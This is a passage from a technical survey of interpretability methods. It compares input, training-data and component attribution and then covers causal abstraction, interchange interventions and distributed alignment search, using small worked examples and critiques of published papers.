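Lenses, probes and SAEs describe what a hidden state contains. Attribution methods divide responsibility for an output among the things that produced it. If a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", a researcher may want to know how much each word of the prompt, each training document or each attention head contributed to the score for "Paris". Three research communities have worked on these questions, mostly separately and with different names for similar ideas. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the methods differ mainly in what receives the scores and that they share three techniques: perturbation, gradients and linear approximation. (This is not the team that wrote *Locate, Steer,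 and Improve*. It also presented the work under the title *Building Bridges, Not Walls*.)

### One method of each kind for each target

In the table, $F$ is the model's score for "Paris", $x$ the input, $\tilde x$ a neutral baseline, $D$ the training set, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $L$ its training loss. A component has the value $o$ in one run and $\tilde o$ in another. In the last row, $s$ is a list of ones and zeros marking which parts are present.

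| | Input features | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Occlusion: $F(x)-F(x_{i\to\tilde x_i})$ | Leave-one-out: $F_D(x)-F_{D\setminus j}(x)$ | Activation patching: $F(do(o\leftarrow\tilde o))-F(o)$ |
| Gradient | Gradient × input: $x_i\,\partial F/\partial x_i$ | Influence function: $\nabla_\theta L(x)^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(x_j)$ | Attribution patching: $\nabla_oF\cdot(\tilde o-o)$ |
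| Linear approximation | LIME: fit $F(x_s)\approx\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_is_i$ | Datamodel: fit $F_{D_s}(x)\approx\phi_0+\sum_j\phi_js_j$ | COAR: fit $F_{o_s}(x)\approx\phi_0+\sum_k\phi_ks_k$ |

The methods in the first row remove or replace one part and measure the change. Occlusion covers part of an image with a grey square, leave-one-out deletes a training example and retrains the model, and activation patching replaces a component's value. The patching formulas have the opposite sign because they record the effect of the replacement. The methods in the last row remove many different sets of parts and fit a linear regression to the resulting scores, using each coefficient as a part's attribution. LIME does this with input features, Ilyas and colleagues (2022) did it by training models on different subsets of the data, and Shah and colleagues (2024) did it by switching off sets of components.

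The gradient methods all use the same operation, although they look the least alike. Each treats a part's presence as a continuous variable between 0 and 1 and takes the derivative of the output at the point where every part is fully present. For an input feature, increasing presence from 0 to 1 moves $x_i$ from its baseline to its actual value, so the derivative is $(x_i-\tilde x_i)\,\partial F/\partial x_i$. With a baseline of zero, this is gradient × input. For a component, the same operation gives attribution patching, apart from the sign.

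For a training example, presence is its weight $s_j$ in the loss that training minimises, $\frac1n\sum_js_jL(x_j,\theta)$. Changing the weight moves the minimum. Since the gradient of the loss is zero at a minimum, differentiating that condition gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{ds_j}=-\frac1nH^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(x_j),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. By the chain rule, deleting example $j$ raises the loss on $x$ by about $\frac1n\nabla_\theta L(x)^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(x_j)$. This is the influence function, which Koh and Liang (2017) brought from classical statistics to neural networks. The table leaves out the factor $\frac1n$, which doesn't affect the ranking of examples.

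We can check the estimate's accuracy on a model with one parameter that learns the average of the numbers 0, 0, 0 and 4, using the loss $\frac12(x_j-\theta)^2$. Training gives $\theta=1$. The influence function predicts that deleting the 4 will lower $\theta$ by 0.75, while retraining lowers it by 1. For this model the estimate is always $(n-1)/n$ of the true change, so with a thousand examples it would be off by only 0.1%, but neural networks have no such guarantee.

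### Two inputs that can replace each other

Methods this similar can still give very different scores. One example is the function $f(a,b)=\min(a+b,1)$ at the input $(1,1)$, with the baseline $(0,0)$. Changing either $a$ or $b$ from 0 to 1 raises the output to 1, and changing the other as well doesn't raise it further.

| Method | Calculation for $a$ | Score for $a$ and for $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one input | $f(1,1)-f(0,1)$ | 0 |
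| Gradient × input | $1\times0$ | 0 |
| Shapley value | $\frac12[f(1,0)-f(0,0)]+\frac12[f(1,1)-f(0,1)]$ | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | $\int_0^1\partial_af(t,t)\,dt$ | 0.5 |
| Restore one input | $f(1,0)-f(0,0)$ | 1 |

Removing either input doesn't change the output, because the other is enough to produce it. The gradient is also zero at $(1,1)$, since a small change in either input leaves the sum above 1. The two results agree because, as *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) points out, gradient × input is a first-order estimate of the effect of setting an input to zero.

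The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. It adds the inputs one at a time and averages each input's contribution over every possible order. Here the first input added contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, so each averages 0.5. Integrated gradients raises both inputs together from the baseline. The gradient for each input is 1 until both reach 0.5, and 0 after that.

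In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje used a small network with this behaviour to explain why both removal and gradients can miss inputs that matter. They add that gradient × input doesn't solve the problem. Zhang, Han and colleagues credit gradient × input with mitigating gradient saturation, but it doesn't help in this example, because multiplying a zero gradient by the input still gives zero. Their printed formula for the Shapley value also omits the division by the number of inputs, so it would give 1 here instead of 0.5.

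All five scores are correct. A score of 0 means that the output would stay the same without $a$, and a score of 1 means that $a$ would have been enough by itself. But the two zeros add up to 0 and the two ones to 2, while the output rose by 1 from the baseline. Only the Shapley value and integrated gradients give scores that add up to that change.

Shapley values and integrated gradients don't always divide the output among the inputs in the same way. Take $\min(a,b)$ at $(2,1)$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$. Raising either input alone leaves the output at 0, so each input gets a Shapley value of 0.5. But $b$ is the smaller input all along the straight path from the baseline, so integrated gradients assigns 1 to $b$ and 0 to $a$.

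### Earlier frameworks for input attribution

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, tried to settle such differences with a theorem. They noticed that six methods, including LIME and Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT, all explain a prediction with a sum,

$$g(s)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^m\phi_is_i,$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if input $i$ is present and 0 if not. They then stated three properties that the scores $\phi_i$ should have. Under local accuracy, the scores and $\phi_0$ add up to the model's output. Under missingness, an absent input gets zero. Consistency compares two models: if an input contributes at least as much in the second as in the first, whatever other inputs are present, its score must not be lower in the second. Only one set of scores has all three properties, namely the Shapley values

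$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)],$$

where $v(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ are present. Lundberg and Lee call their version of these values SHAP.

They also showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if each combination of inputs is weighted by $\frac{m-1}{\binom{m}{|s|}|s|(m-|s|)}$, where $|s|$ counts the inputs present. The weight is infinite when all or none are present, so the regression must match the model exactly in those two cases. In the example, this fixes $\phi_0=0$ and $\phi_a+\phi_b=1$. Under those constraints, the closest fit to $f(1,0)=1$ and $f(0,1)=1$ is $\phi_a=\phi_b=0.5$. An ordinary regression on all four combinations also gives slopes of 0.5, but its constant is 0.25, so it violates local accuracy by predicting 1.25 at $(1,1)$ instead of 1.

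The theorem gives a unique way to divide the output only after someone defines $v(S)$ for missing inputs. Few models accept missing inputs, so SHAP averages the output over the values the missing inputs might have had. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are always equal in the data and are 0 half of the time. With both missing, the average output of $\min(a+b,1)$ is 0.5. Once either is known to be 1, the output is 1. The Shapley values of $a$ and $b$ are now 0.25 each instead of 0.5, although the function and the values of $a$ and $b$ haven't changed.

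Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, made this decision an explicit part of their framework. They describe 26 methods by three independent choices:

- how to remove inputs, for example by setting them to zero, blurring them, drawing them from a distribution or training a separate model without them
- which behaviour to measure, such as a single prediction or the loss over a dataset
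- how to summarise the results, for example by removing one input, adding one input or computing Shapley values

Occlusion, for instance, sets inputs to zero, measures the prediction and removes one input at a time. Many combinations of these choices had not been tried, and Covert and colleagues used some of them to create more than 60 new methods. Only one of the 26 existing methods summarises an input's influence by adding it alone, starting with no inputs, which gives 1 in the example.

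They argue that removed inputs should take values from their distribution given the inputs that remain, because only this is consistent with the axioms of probability. But on the same data, where $a$ and $b$ are always equal, this method again gives both inputs 0.25 for the function $f(a,b)=a$, which ignores $b$. This function and $\min(a+b,1)$ always produce the same output on such data, so no method that only tries realistic inputs can tell them apart. That may not matter to someone who wants to know what the data reveal about the output, but someone who wants to know how the model works would need to try unrealistic inputs.

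The framework doesn't cover gradients. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, brought four gradient methods together with four that delete or alter inputs. (Han and Lakkaraju are also among the authors of the 2025 position paper.) In their account, every method approximates the model $f$ near an input $x_0$ by a simpler function $g$, usually a linear one:

$$g^*=\arg\min_{g}\ \mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mathcal Z}\,\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi).$$

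The methods differ in the neighbourhood $\mathcal Z$, which determines how $\xi$ changes the input, and in the loss $\ell$. LIME, occlusion and SHAP's regression switch inputs on and off and minimise the squared error in the output. The gradient methods match the slopes of $g$ to those of the output. For integrated gradients, $\xi$ scales the whole input by a random factor $t$ between 0 and 1, and the slope of the output with respect to each input's scaling is $x_i\,\partial_if(tx)$. A linear $g$ has constant slopes, and the constant that minimises the mean squared error to a varying quantity is its average. So the best linear $g$ has weights $x_i\int_0^1\partial_if(tx)\,dt$, which is integrated gradients with a baseline of zero.

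Occlusion fits Han and colleagues' framework less directly. They list its neighbourhood as $x_0$ multiplied by a vector with a single 1. Read literally, this keeps one input and deletes all the others, which gives 1 in the example, whereas occlusion gives 0. The equivalence therefore depends on a loss chosen to convert the first result into the second. Their framework also leaves out DeepLIFT, which Lundberg and Lee's includes.

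Their no-free-lunch theorem concerns an explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood. In some other neighbourhood, its worst error is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any function of the same simple kind could achieve over all inputs. This isn't surprising, since a straight line can't follow a curve everywhere. For $\min(a+b,1)$, the gradient at $(1,1)$ gives a constant 1, which is exact wherever $a+b\ge1$ but wrong by 1 at the baseline, $(0,0)$. The Shapley values give $0.5a+0.5b$, which is right at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ but wrong by 0.5 at $(1,0)$. Every linear function is wrong by at least 0.25 at one or more of the four corners. The best explanation therefore depends on which changes to the input one cares about.

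Han and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing a method, which is that the explanation of a linear model should recover that model. For continuous inputs, plain gradients pass this test, while integrated gradients and SHAP fail it because they return each weight multiplied by the input. But for $f(a)=3a$ at $a=2$, the slope 3 and the contribution 6 are both accurate descriptions, so the rule mostly expresses a preference for slopes. The rule is more useful for detecting real failures, such as when a method that only switches inputs on and off can't recover a sine wave that is zero in both positions.

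### The two directions of activation patching

The example carries over to components almost unchanged. Suppose two attention heads can each supply the answer "Paris", and the score is $\min(a+b,1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the heads' values. Both values are 1 in a clean run and 0 in a corrupted run, where noise hides the word "France". Replacing one head's value in the clean run with its corrupted value leaves the score at 1, so the head's effect is 0. Putting one head's clean value into the corrupted run raises the score from 0 to 1, so its effect is 1. Knocking out a component works in the first direction. Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used to locate facts, works in the second.

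The opposite happens when both heads are necessary, as in $\min(a,b)$. Corrupting either head in the clean run then destroys the answer, while restoring either one in the corrupted run has no effect. Removing one of two parts leads to the same state as restoring the other, so the two effects always add up to the full change ($0+1$ in the first case and $1+0$ in the second).

Zhang, Han and colleagues write that patching clean activations into a corrupted run shows whether those activations are sufficient and necessary. In a case with two heads where neither is necessary, this patching would identify each head as sufficient. A researcher who wants to test both properties also has to patch corrupted activations into a clean run.

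Attribution patching has the same two directions, depending on which run the gradient is taken in. For each of the redundant heads, the gradient and the resulting estimate are both 0 in the clean run and both 1 in the corrupted run. Each estimate agrees with the patching experiment that starts from the same run. Cirillo and colleagues mix up the two directions. Their worked example inserts activations from the base run into the target run, but their formula takes the gradient in the base run and moves towards the target. It therefore approximates the reverse of the experiment they describe, so for redundant components it can give 0 where the experiment gives 1. Averaging the gradient over the path between the runs, as Hanna and colleagues did for edges, would give 0.5 in either direction.

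### How much the methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues (2022) coined the term "disagreement problem" for cases where methods explain the same prediction differently. Han, who co-wrote that paper, and colleagues summarise its findings, which are that methods often disagree in practice and that practitioners have no principled way to choose between them, so they rely on rules of thumb such as personal preference. Zhang, Han and colleagues write that Adebayo and colleagues (2018) showed that gradient methods can contradict one another and sometimes do no better than random baselines.

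Han and colleagues' experiment suggests that much of the disagreement is between two groups of methods. They applied seven methods to 100 predictions of a neural network that estimates a country's life expectancy from 20 health, economic and demographic figures. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, gave similar scores and formed one group. LIME, SHAP's regression, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input formed the other. Part of the gap comes from a difference in units, since the first group's scores are slopes and the second group's are contributions.

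In the two-input example, some methods in the second group give 0 and others give 0.5. They mostly agreed on this network, which suggests that few of its inputs could fully replace each other. However, Han and colleagues measured distances between whole lists of scores, which don't show how often the top-ranked input differed. The methods may agree less on text, because a long prompt often states the same fact twice.

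They also tested how well each method finds unimportant inputs, by changing the inputs it ranked lowest and measuring how little the prediction moved. The second group did best when those inputs were set to zero, and the first group did best when random noise was added. A method therefore scores better when the test changes inputs in the same way the method does. Common tests of attribution have a similar bias in how they treat redundant parts, since keeping only the highest-scoring parts tests whether they are sufficient, while deleting them tests whether they are necessary.

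### What attributions can't guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output, and linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. For moderately rich classes of models, a condition that neural networks easily meet, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves.

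A function of one input shows how this can happen. Suppose $f(0)=0$ and $f(1)=1$. With a baseline of 0, completeness forces the score at $x=1$ to be 1. But the function could be rising at that point or falling from an earlier peak of 1.2. The score is the same in both cases, so a loan applicant can't use it to learn whether a slightly higher income would help. Evaluating $f(1.01)$ would answer that question. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly advise defining the task first and then querying the model directly, since repeated evaluations can outperform more complex methods.

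The plain gradient would also answer the applicant's question if the change is small enough. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) examines how much a user learns from such an answer. The analysis starts from all the functions that the model could be, given its prediction at one point. An explanation rules some of them out, and it counts as informative only if the remaining set has lower Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how well a set of functions can fit random noise. By this definition, a gradient isn't informative about differentiable functions in general, because a function can have any slope at one point and do almost anything nearby. SHAP isn't informative about decision trees of unlimited depth.

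Günther and colleagues also give conditions under which explanations become informative again. Gradients become informative if the model's slopes and curvature are small. For example, if the curvature is at most 1 in every direction, the linear prediction is wrong by at most 0.005 within a distance of 0.1. SHAP becomes informative for shallow trees. A developer could also certify that an explanation holds throughout a region and not just at one point. They doubt that current methods could satisfy the right to an explanation in the European Union's AI Act without such additions.

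Their definition suits a bank customer who receives an explanation and can't inspect the model. It matters less to a researcher who has the whole network and can check a gradient by actually making the replacement. Günther and colleagues restrict their results to explanations of inputs and treat mechanistic interpretability as a separate field.

A third result, from *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), is a computer-verified proof that no ranking of inputs that carry nearly the same information can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" means that the ranking puts every pair in order. If $a$ and $b$ are almost identical, one training run may produce a model that relies on $a$ and another an equally good model that relies on $b$. A faithful ranking that orders $a$ and $b$ would have to differ between the two models, so it couldn't be stable. Combining the rankings of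 many models can avoid this conflict, but two interchangeable inputs should then come out roughly tied, which gives up completeness. Someone who wants to explain one particular network doesn't need stability across training runs, so the conflict doesn't arise.

### What carries over between the three targets

Much of the transfer of techniques between input, data and component attribution happened before anyone proposed the unified view. Ghorbani and Zou applied Shapley values to training data in 2019 and to neurons in 2020. Researchers have also extended integrated gradients from inputs to neurons and to the connections between components. Zhang, Han and colleagues point to combinations that nobody has tried, such as using second derivatives to study interactions between components, as others have done for inputs and training data. They also suggest steering a model towards truthfulness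 by using data attribution to choose the training examples, component attribution to choose the layer and input attribution to choose the token. They ran no experiments on this and concede that the existing choices may already be the best.

The redundancy problem also applies to training data. If either of two documents is enough to teach a model the capital of France, deleting only one changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score of 0. Data Shapley would divide the credit between them.

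The same technique can take far more computation on training data than on inputs. Occlusion on a prompt of 100 words takes 101 runs of the model. Leave-one-out on a million documents takes a million and one training runs, and exact Shapley values would require training on every possible subset. Influence functions therefore matter more for data than gradients do for inputs, where the direct experiment is often practical. Researchers have applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, but only by approximating $H$, which for a model of that size would have more than $10^{21}$ entries. Some of the methods in Covert and colleagues' framework also train a new model without the input in question, so they need a lot of computation for the same reason.

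Retraining also adds randomness. Deleting the same word from a fixed network's input always gives the same output, but two training runs on the same data can produce different models. The effect of one document may be smaller than the difference between runs, so the TRAK method averages its scores over several trained models.

The gradient methods also rest on different assumptions. A gradient with respect to an input or activation is exact at that point. The influence function assumes that training has reached the minimum of a strictly convex loss, which is rarely true of a neural network. Users often have to adjust $H$ before they can invert it.

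Integrated gradients doesn't transfer directly to training data. The equivalent path would raise the weight of every training example at once from 0 to 1. But multiplying the entire loss by, say, 0.3 doesn't move its minimum, so the model would stay the same along the whole path (leaving aside any penalty on large parameters). Zhang, Han and colleagues compare integrated gradients with TracIn, which sums the products of training and test gradients over the steps of training. TracIn follows the parameters from their initial to their final values, while integrated gradients follows the input from a baseline. The researchers acknowledge that the two methods share high-level ideas but not algorithms.

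Training data are the easiest of the three in one respect, because it is clear what it means for a document to be absent from a training set. A missing word or component needs a substitute, such as zero, an average or a value from another run, and the choice affects the score.

Components cause a further difficulty because they act on each other. Suppose that head 2 copies the value of head 1, and the score depends only on head 2. Corrupting head 1 in the clean run removes the correct answer, because head 2 copies the corrupted value. Restoring head 2 in the corrupted run restores the answer. For two inputs these effects would have to add up to 1, but here they add up to 2. This happens because a component can be "present" in two ways, since the researcher can either hold it at its clean value or let it compute its value from whatever it receives. Inputs and training examples don't have this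 ambiguity, so a method that specifies only which parts are present can't be applied to components until the researcher chooses one of the two meanings.

The word "attribution" also has a meaning that Zhang, Han and colleagues' framework doesn't cover. When a language model generates the claim that the moon is 3,475 kilometres across, a user may want a source that confirms the figure, whether or not the model was trained on it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call this corroborative attribution, and the tracing of influential training data contributive attribution. Their framework covers both by scoring every pair of a statement and a source and keeping the pairs above a threshold, with only the scoring function and the set of permitted sources changing between the two. The two kinds of attribution can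 identify quite different documents, because methods for tracing training data sometimes flag documents whose content has nothing to do with the answer. Someone looking for the origin of a false claim would need documents that both influenced the model and contain the claim.

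## Causal abstraction: methods as interventions on a causal model

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) treat an interpretation of a network as a second, simpler causal model, such as a short algorithm whose variables a person can understand. The interpretation is accurate to the extent that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same result as making the matching change in the network. It is meant to explain what a component such as an attention head computes, whereas an attribution score can show that the head matters to an output without explaining its computation. Geiger and colleagues argue that this idea gives mechanistic interpretability a theoretical foundation, and that patching, circuit analysis, SAEs, steering and several other methods are special cases of it.

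### Adding three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) explains the idea with a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. One hypothesis is that the network first computes $S=x+y$ and then $S+z$. Correct answers can't confirm this, because a network that first computes $y+z$ gives the same answers.

To test the hypothesis, a researcher picks a component that might hold $S$ and runs the network on two inputs. For the base input $(1,2,3)$, the algorithm has $S=3$ and outputs 6. For the source input $(4,5,6)$, it has $S=9$. If the algorithm runs on the base input but with $S$ set to 9, it outputs $9+3=12$. So if the component holds $S$, copying its value from the source run into the base run should make the network output 12. An output of 6 would suggest that the component has no effect, and an output of 15 would suggest that it already holds the whole sum.

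An output of 12 still wouldn't show that the component holds $x+y$. If it held $y+z$, the swap would bring in 11 from the source, and the output would be $1+11=12$. If it held $x+z$, the output would be $2+10=12$. All three hypotheses predict 12 because each source number is 3 larger than its base number. With the source $(4,6,9)$, they predict 13, 16 and 15 respectively, so one swap can distinguish them.

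This swap is an interchange intervention. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives a formula for it, which we can shorten to

$$\mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal M,b,s,V)=\mathcal M_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b).$$

Here $\mathcal M$ is either the network or the algorithm, $b$ is the base input, $s$ is the source input, and $V(s)$ is the value that the chosen variables take on the source. For a network, this is activation patching, and Geiger and colleagues propose treating the two names as synonyms. Of the other operations that people call patching, they class inserting noise or zeros as ablation and consider the transformations in Patchscopes closer to steering.

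An alignment specifies which part of the network corresponds to which variable of the algorithm. It first divides the neurons into groups that don't overlap, one for each variable, with an extra group for neurons that the algorithm ignores. Each group except the ignored one then has a function that translates its activations into a value of its variable. Together these functions give a map $\tau$ from states of the network $\mathcal L$ to states of the algorithm $\mathcal H$, and a map $\omega$ from interventions on one to interventions on the other. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if

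$$\tau(\mathcal L_i)=\mathcal H_{\omega(i)}$$

for every intervention $i$ that has a counterpart, where each side stands for all the values that result.

Real networks rarely meet this condition, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and source are always the same input, IIA is ordinary accuracy. Suppose the numbers run from 1 to 10 and the component actually holds $y+z$. The hypothesis that it holds $x+y$ then predicts the right output only when $x$ and $z$ change by the same amount between base and source. This happens for 6.7% of random pairs, which is therefore the wrong hypothesis's IIA, although its ordinary accuracy is 100%.

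IIA is a weaker test than exact abstraction because it compares only outputs. Suppose the component holds $x+y$, but the algorithm's variable stores the pair $(x,y)$. After a swap, the network and the algorithm produce the same output for every base and source, so the IIA is 100%. But the value 3 in the component could stand for $(1,2)$ or $(2,1)$, so no function can translate it into a pair. Geiger and colleagues note that abstraction fails when, as here, inputs with different high-level values produce the same activations.

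A single algorithm may also fit only part of a network. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) studies a GPT-2 small model trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. It considers five hypotheses about the state of a layer: nothing has been added yet, one of the three possible pairs has been added, or everything has been added. Comparing the IIA of these hypotheses at each layer shows how far the addition has progressed. The paper argues for combining hypotheses because each may be only partly faithful.

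### Variables spread over several neurons

Dividing neurons into groups fails when the network spreads a variable over neurons that also carry another variable. Suppose a layer has two neurons, $n_1=S+z$ and $n_2=S-z$, and the output is $n_1$. The layer's state is $(6,0)$ for the base input $(1,2,3)$ and $(15,3)$ for the source input $(4,5,6)$. Replacing $S$ alone with its source value should give $9+3=12$. Copying $n_1$ from the source gives 15 instead, and copying $n_2$ leaves the output at 6, even though $S$ can be computed from the layer as $(n_1+n_2)/2$.

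Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method of *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), looks for such combinations. It rotates the hidden state into new coordinates, swaps some of them and rotates back. If the columns of $P$ are the chosen directions, at right angles and of length 1, the base state becomes

$$h_b+PP^\top(h_s-h_b).$$

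In the example, swapping the component along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ changes $(6,0)$ to $(12,6)$, and the output is 12. DAS finds its directions by gradient descent, usually by minimising the cross-entropy between the network's output after the swap and the output the algorithm predicts.

Geiger and colleagues demonstrate the whole procedure on a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. They set a network's weights by hand to implement this algorithm and verified by computer that the abstraction is exact for every swap in their test set, including the $81^3$ (about 531,000) swaps that take the two intermediate results from different source inputs. In a network trained on the task, the algorithm is not apparent from the weights, but DAS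 can find a rotation under which the algorithm fits.

### Other methods in the same terms

The table shows how Geiger and colleagues describe each method and what it needs beyond the basic definitions.

| Method | In causal abstraction | What it needs in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Interchange intervention | Nothing |
| Causal mediation | Interchange on the middle variable of a chain | Nothing |
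| Path patching | Interchange with a value taken from another interchange | Nothing |
| DAS | Interchange after a learned rotation | The variable must occupy a linear subspace |
| Concept erasure, circuit analysis | A switch with two positions, intact and ablated | A stated behaviour for the ablated network |
| Causal scrubbing | The same switch | All its random replacements must count as one position |
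| SAE | A change of coordinates | Perfect reconstruction, and a way to match features to variables |
| Linear probe | A change of coordinates | An intervention to show that the subspace matters |
| Steering | A separate class of interventions | A rule for what each steering edit means in the algorithm |

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a chosen component. Its algorithm is a chain from input to component to output. Geiger and colleagues define the indirect effect of changing the input from $x$ to $x'$ as the output on $x'$ minus the output on $x'$ when the component keeps its value from $x$. If the input affects the output only through the component, the indirect effect equals the total effect of changing the input. But the two can also be equal when the input affects the output through other components. When two heads are both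 necessary, as with $\min(a,b)$ in the previous section, each head's indirect effect would seem to equal the total effect.

Path patching narrows the intervention to one connection. To test whether head 1 affects the output through head 3, a researcher first computes the value head 3 would have if head 1 had its source value and the components in between kept their base values. The researcher then inserts only that value of head 3 into a base run. This nests one interchange intervention inside another, which the theory allows without extra assumptions.

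Concept erasure fits causal abstraction less well. The researcher removes information about a concept without replacing it with a value from another input, so the algorithm has no variable for the concept's values, only a switch for whether the concept is erased. The researcher must also specify in advance what errors the erasure should cause. For example, a model without the concept "dog" should give wrong captions to pictures of dogs. A successful erasure shows that the model uses the concept, but, as Geiger and colleagues point out, it doesn't show how.

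Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts from an explicit algorithm but never intervenes on it. If a component holds $S=x+y$, its value on $(1,2,3)$ should be interchangeable with its value on $(2,1,9)$, because $S$ is 3 for both. Scrubbing makes such replacements throughout the network, uses random values for connections that are irrelevant under the hypothesis, and measures how much of the network's performance remains. On $(1,2,3)$, an interchange intervention could set $S$ to 9 and check whether the output becomes 12. Scrubbing checks only whether the output stays at 6, so it tests which differences don't affect the output rather than what happens when $S$ changes.

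The theory treats an SAE's encoder as a change to new coordinates and its decoder as the way back, which works only if the decoder returns the original state exactly. Geiger and colleagues concede that it never does in practice, and the errors that Bhalla and colleagues measured were sometimes large. Even a perfect SAE would, like the lenses, have more scores than the state has dimensions, so changing one feature and decoding may change others too. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) restates constructive abstraction (the kind that groups neurons into variables) in category theory, and describes an SAE's goal as finding an abstraction of the network. This description may be better because an abstraction can discard information.

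A probe's weights also define a subspace, which a researcher can swap like any other. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* contrasts such swaps with probing alone, which establishes only a correlation.

The theory covers input attribution only loosely. LIME compares two models' outputs on similar inputs, so its causal model has only two variables, the input and the output, and shows nothing about what happens between them. Integrated gradients, applied to a layer with the source run's activations as its baseline, gives scores that add up, apart from the sign, to the effect of swapping the whole layer. Geiger and colleagues say this would be an inefficient way to compute a swap.

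Steering differs from all of these because it can put a network in a state that no input produces. For example, a steering vector may change an activation entry that has the same value for every input. Swapping that entry between runs has no effect, but a large steering edit to it could change the output. One can still define what a steering edit corresponds to in the algorithm, but Geiger and colleagues warn that an analysis without interchange interventions may reveal how to control a network's reasoning without revealing how the network reasons.

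### Choosing the unit to intervene on

Mediation analysis describes many published studies more directly than causal abstraction does, because it needs only a unit to intervene on, called a mediator, and not an algorithm to compare with the network. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) sorts the field by what kind of mediator researchers use and how they search for the ones that matter.

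Under this scheme, activation patching and attribution patching of attention heads use the same mediators and differ only in how they search. An SAE provides new mediators but needs a second method to find the relevant ones. DAS learns and finds its mediator in a single step. Geiger and colleagues separate the two choices similarly, treating the coordinates of an SAE as one problem and the matching of features to variables as another.

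Mueller and colleagues discuss when each kind of mediator is most appropriate and call for standard evaluations for comparing them. They also recommend looking for new mediators that are easier for people to interpret, take less compute to find and capture more sophisticated structure than the mostly linear ones now in use.

### When the map is too powerful

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the change of coordinates to be linear. Geiger and colleagues deliberately left this open. They worry that assuming linear representations could rule out meaningful structures, and they say that researchers should determine experimentally whether a particular decomposition is useful.

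Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom can make the experiments uninformative. If a researcher may use any invertible map, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text
- each layer's state still determines the input exactly
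- for every output, each layer has some state that produces it
- the network's neurons can be divided up in an order that matches the algorithm's variables
- the network solves the task

The reason is that the map can act as a huge lookup table. Since the state identifies the input, the table can list the value any variable of any algorithm would have for that input. After a swap, the table can list a state that makes the network produce whatever output the algorithm predicts. For the adding network, $x+y$ and $y+z$ could then both reach an IIA of 100%, even if the network computes neither.

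Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. For hierarchical equality, they used a network with three layers of 16 neurons. With linear maps, the IIA of the obvious algorithm dropped substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that its intermediate results are no longer available there. With nonlinear maps, it stayed near its maximum in every layer. The most powerful maps gave an IIA above 80% even on networks with random weights. But for an algorithm that just copies the first shape to an intermediate variable, IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this failure to maps that were too small, since the shape seems to be present in the hidden states.

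Their second task used sentences like the one about Mary and John, with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's one intermediate variable records the order of the names. The largest model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a nonlinear map with eight layers gave near-perfect IIA throughout training. On models with random weights, the map gave 100% IIA. A random model can't do the task, so the map must have supplied the missing computation.

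Restricting the maps to linear ones may make IIA informative again. The IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, as one would hope if the maps described something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear representations, but they can't formally justify the inference. The maps' IIA also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so linear maps too may partly learn the task.

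In the other result, the nonlinear maps generalised to new sentences with names from training, but their IIA was low when the names were new. A lookup table is therefore a plausible explanation for the earlier scores. A test on new names would have caught this failure, but a powerful enough map might still learn a general rule that the network doesn't use.

Researchers had the same debate about probes, since a complex probe can learn a property by itself instead of reading it from the model. The remedies for probes included control tasks that measure how much a probe can memorise, and Arora and colleagues (2024) have already applied one to causal abstraction. Sutter and colleagues don't propose a general rule. They recommend linear maps if there is reason to think that the relevant features are linear, and otherwise some trade-off between the map's complexity and its accuracy. (Even with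 simple maps, several algorithms can fit the same network.)

### When one direction does more than the whole state

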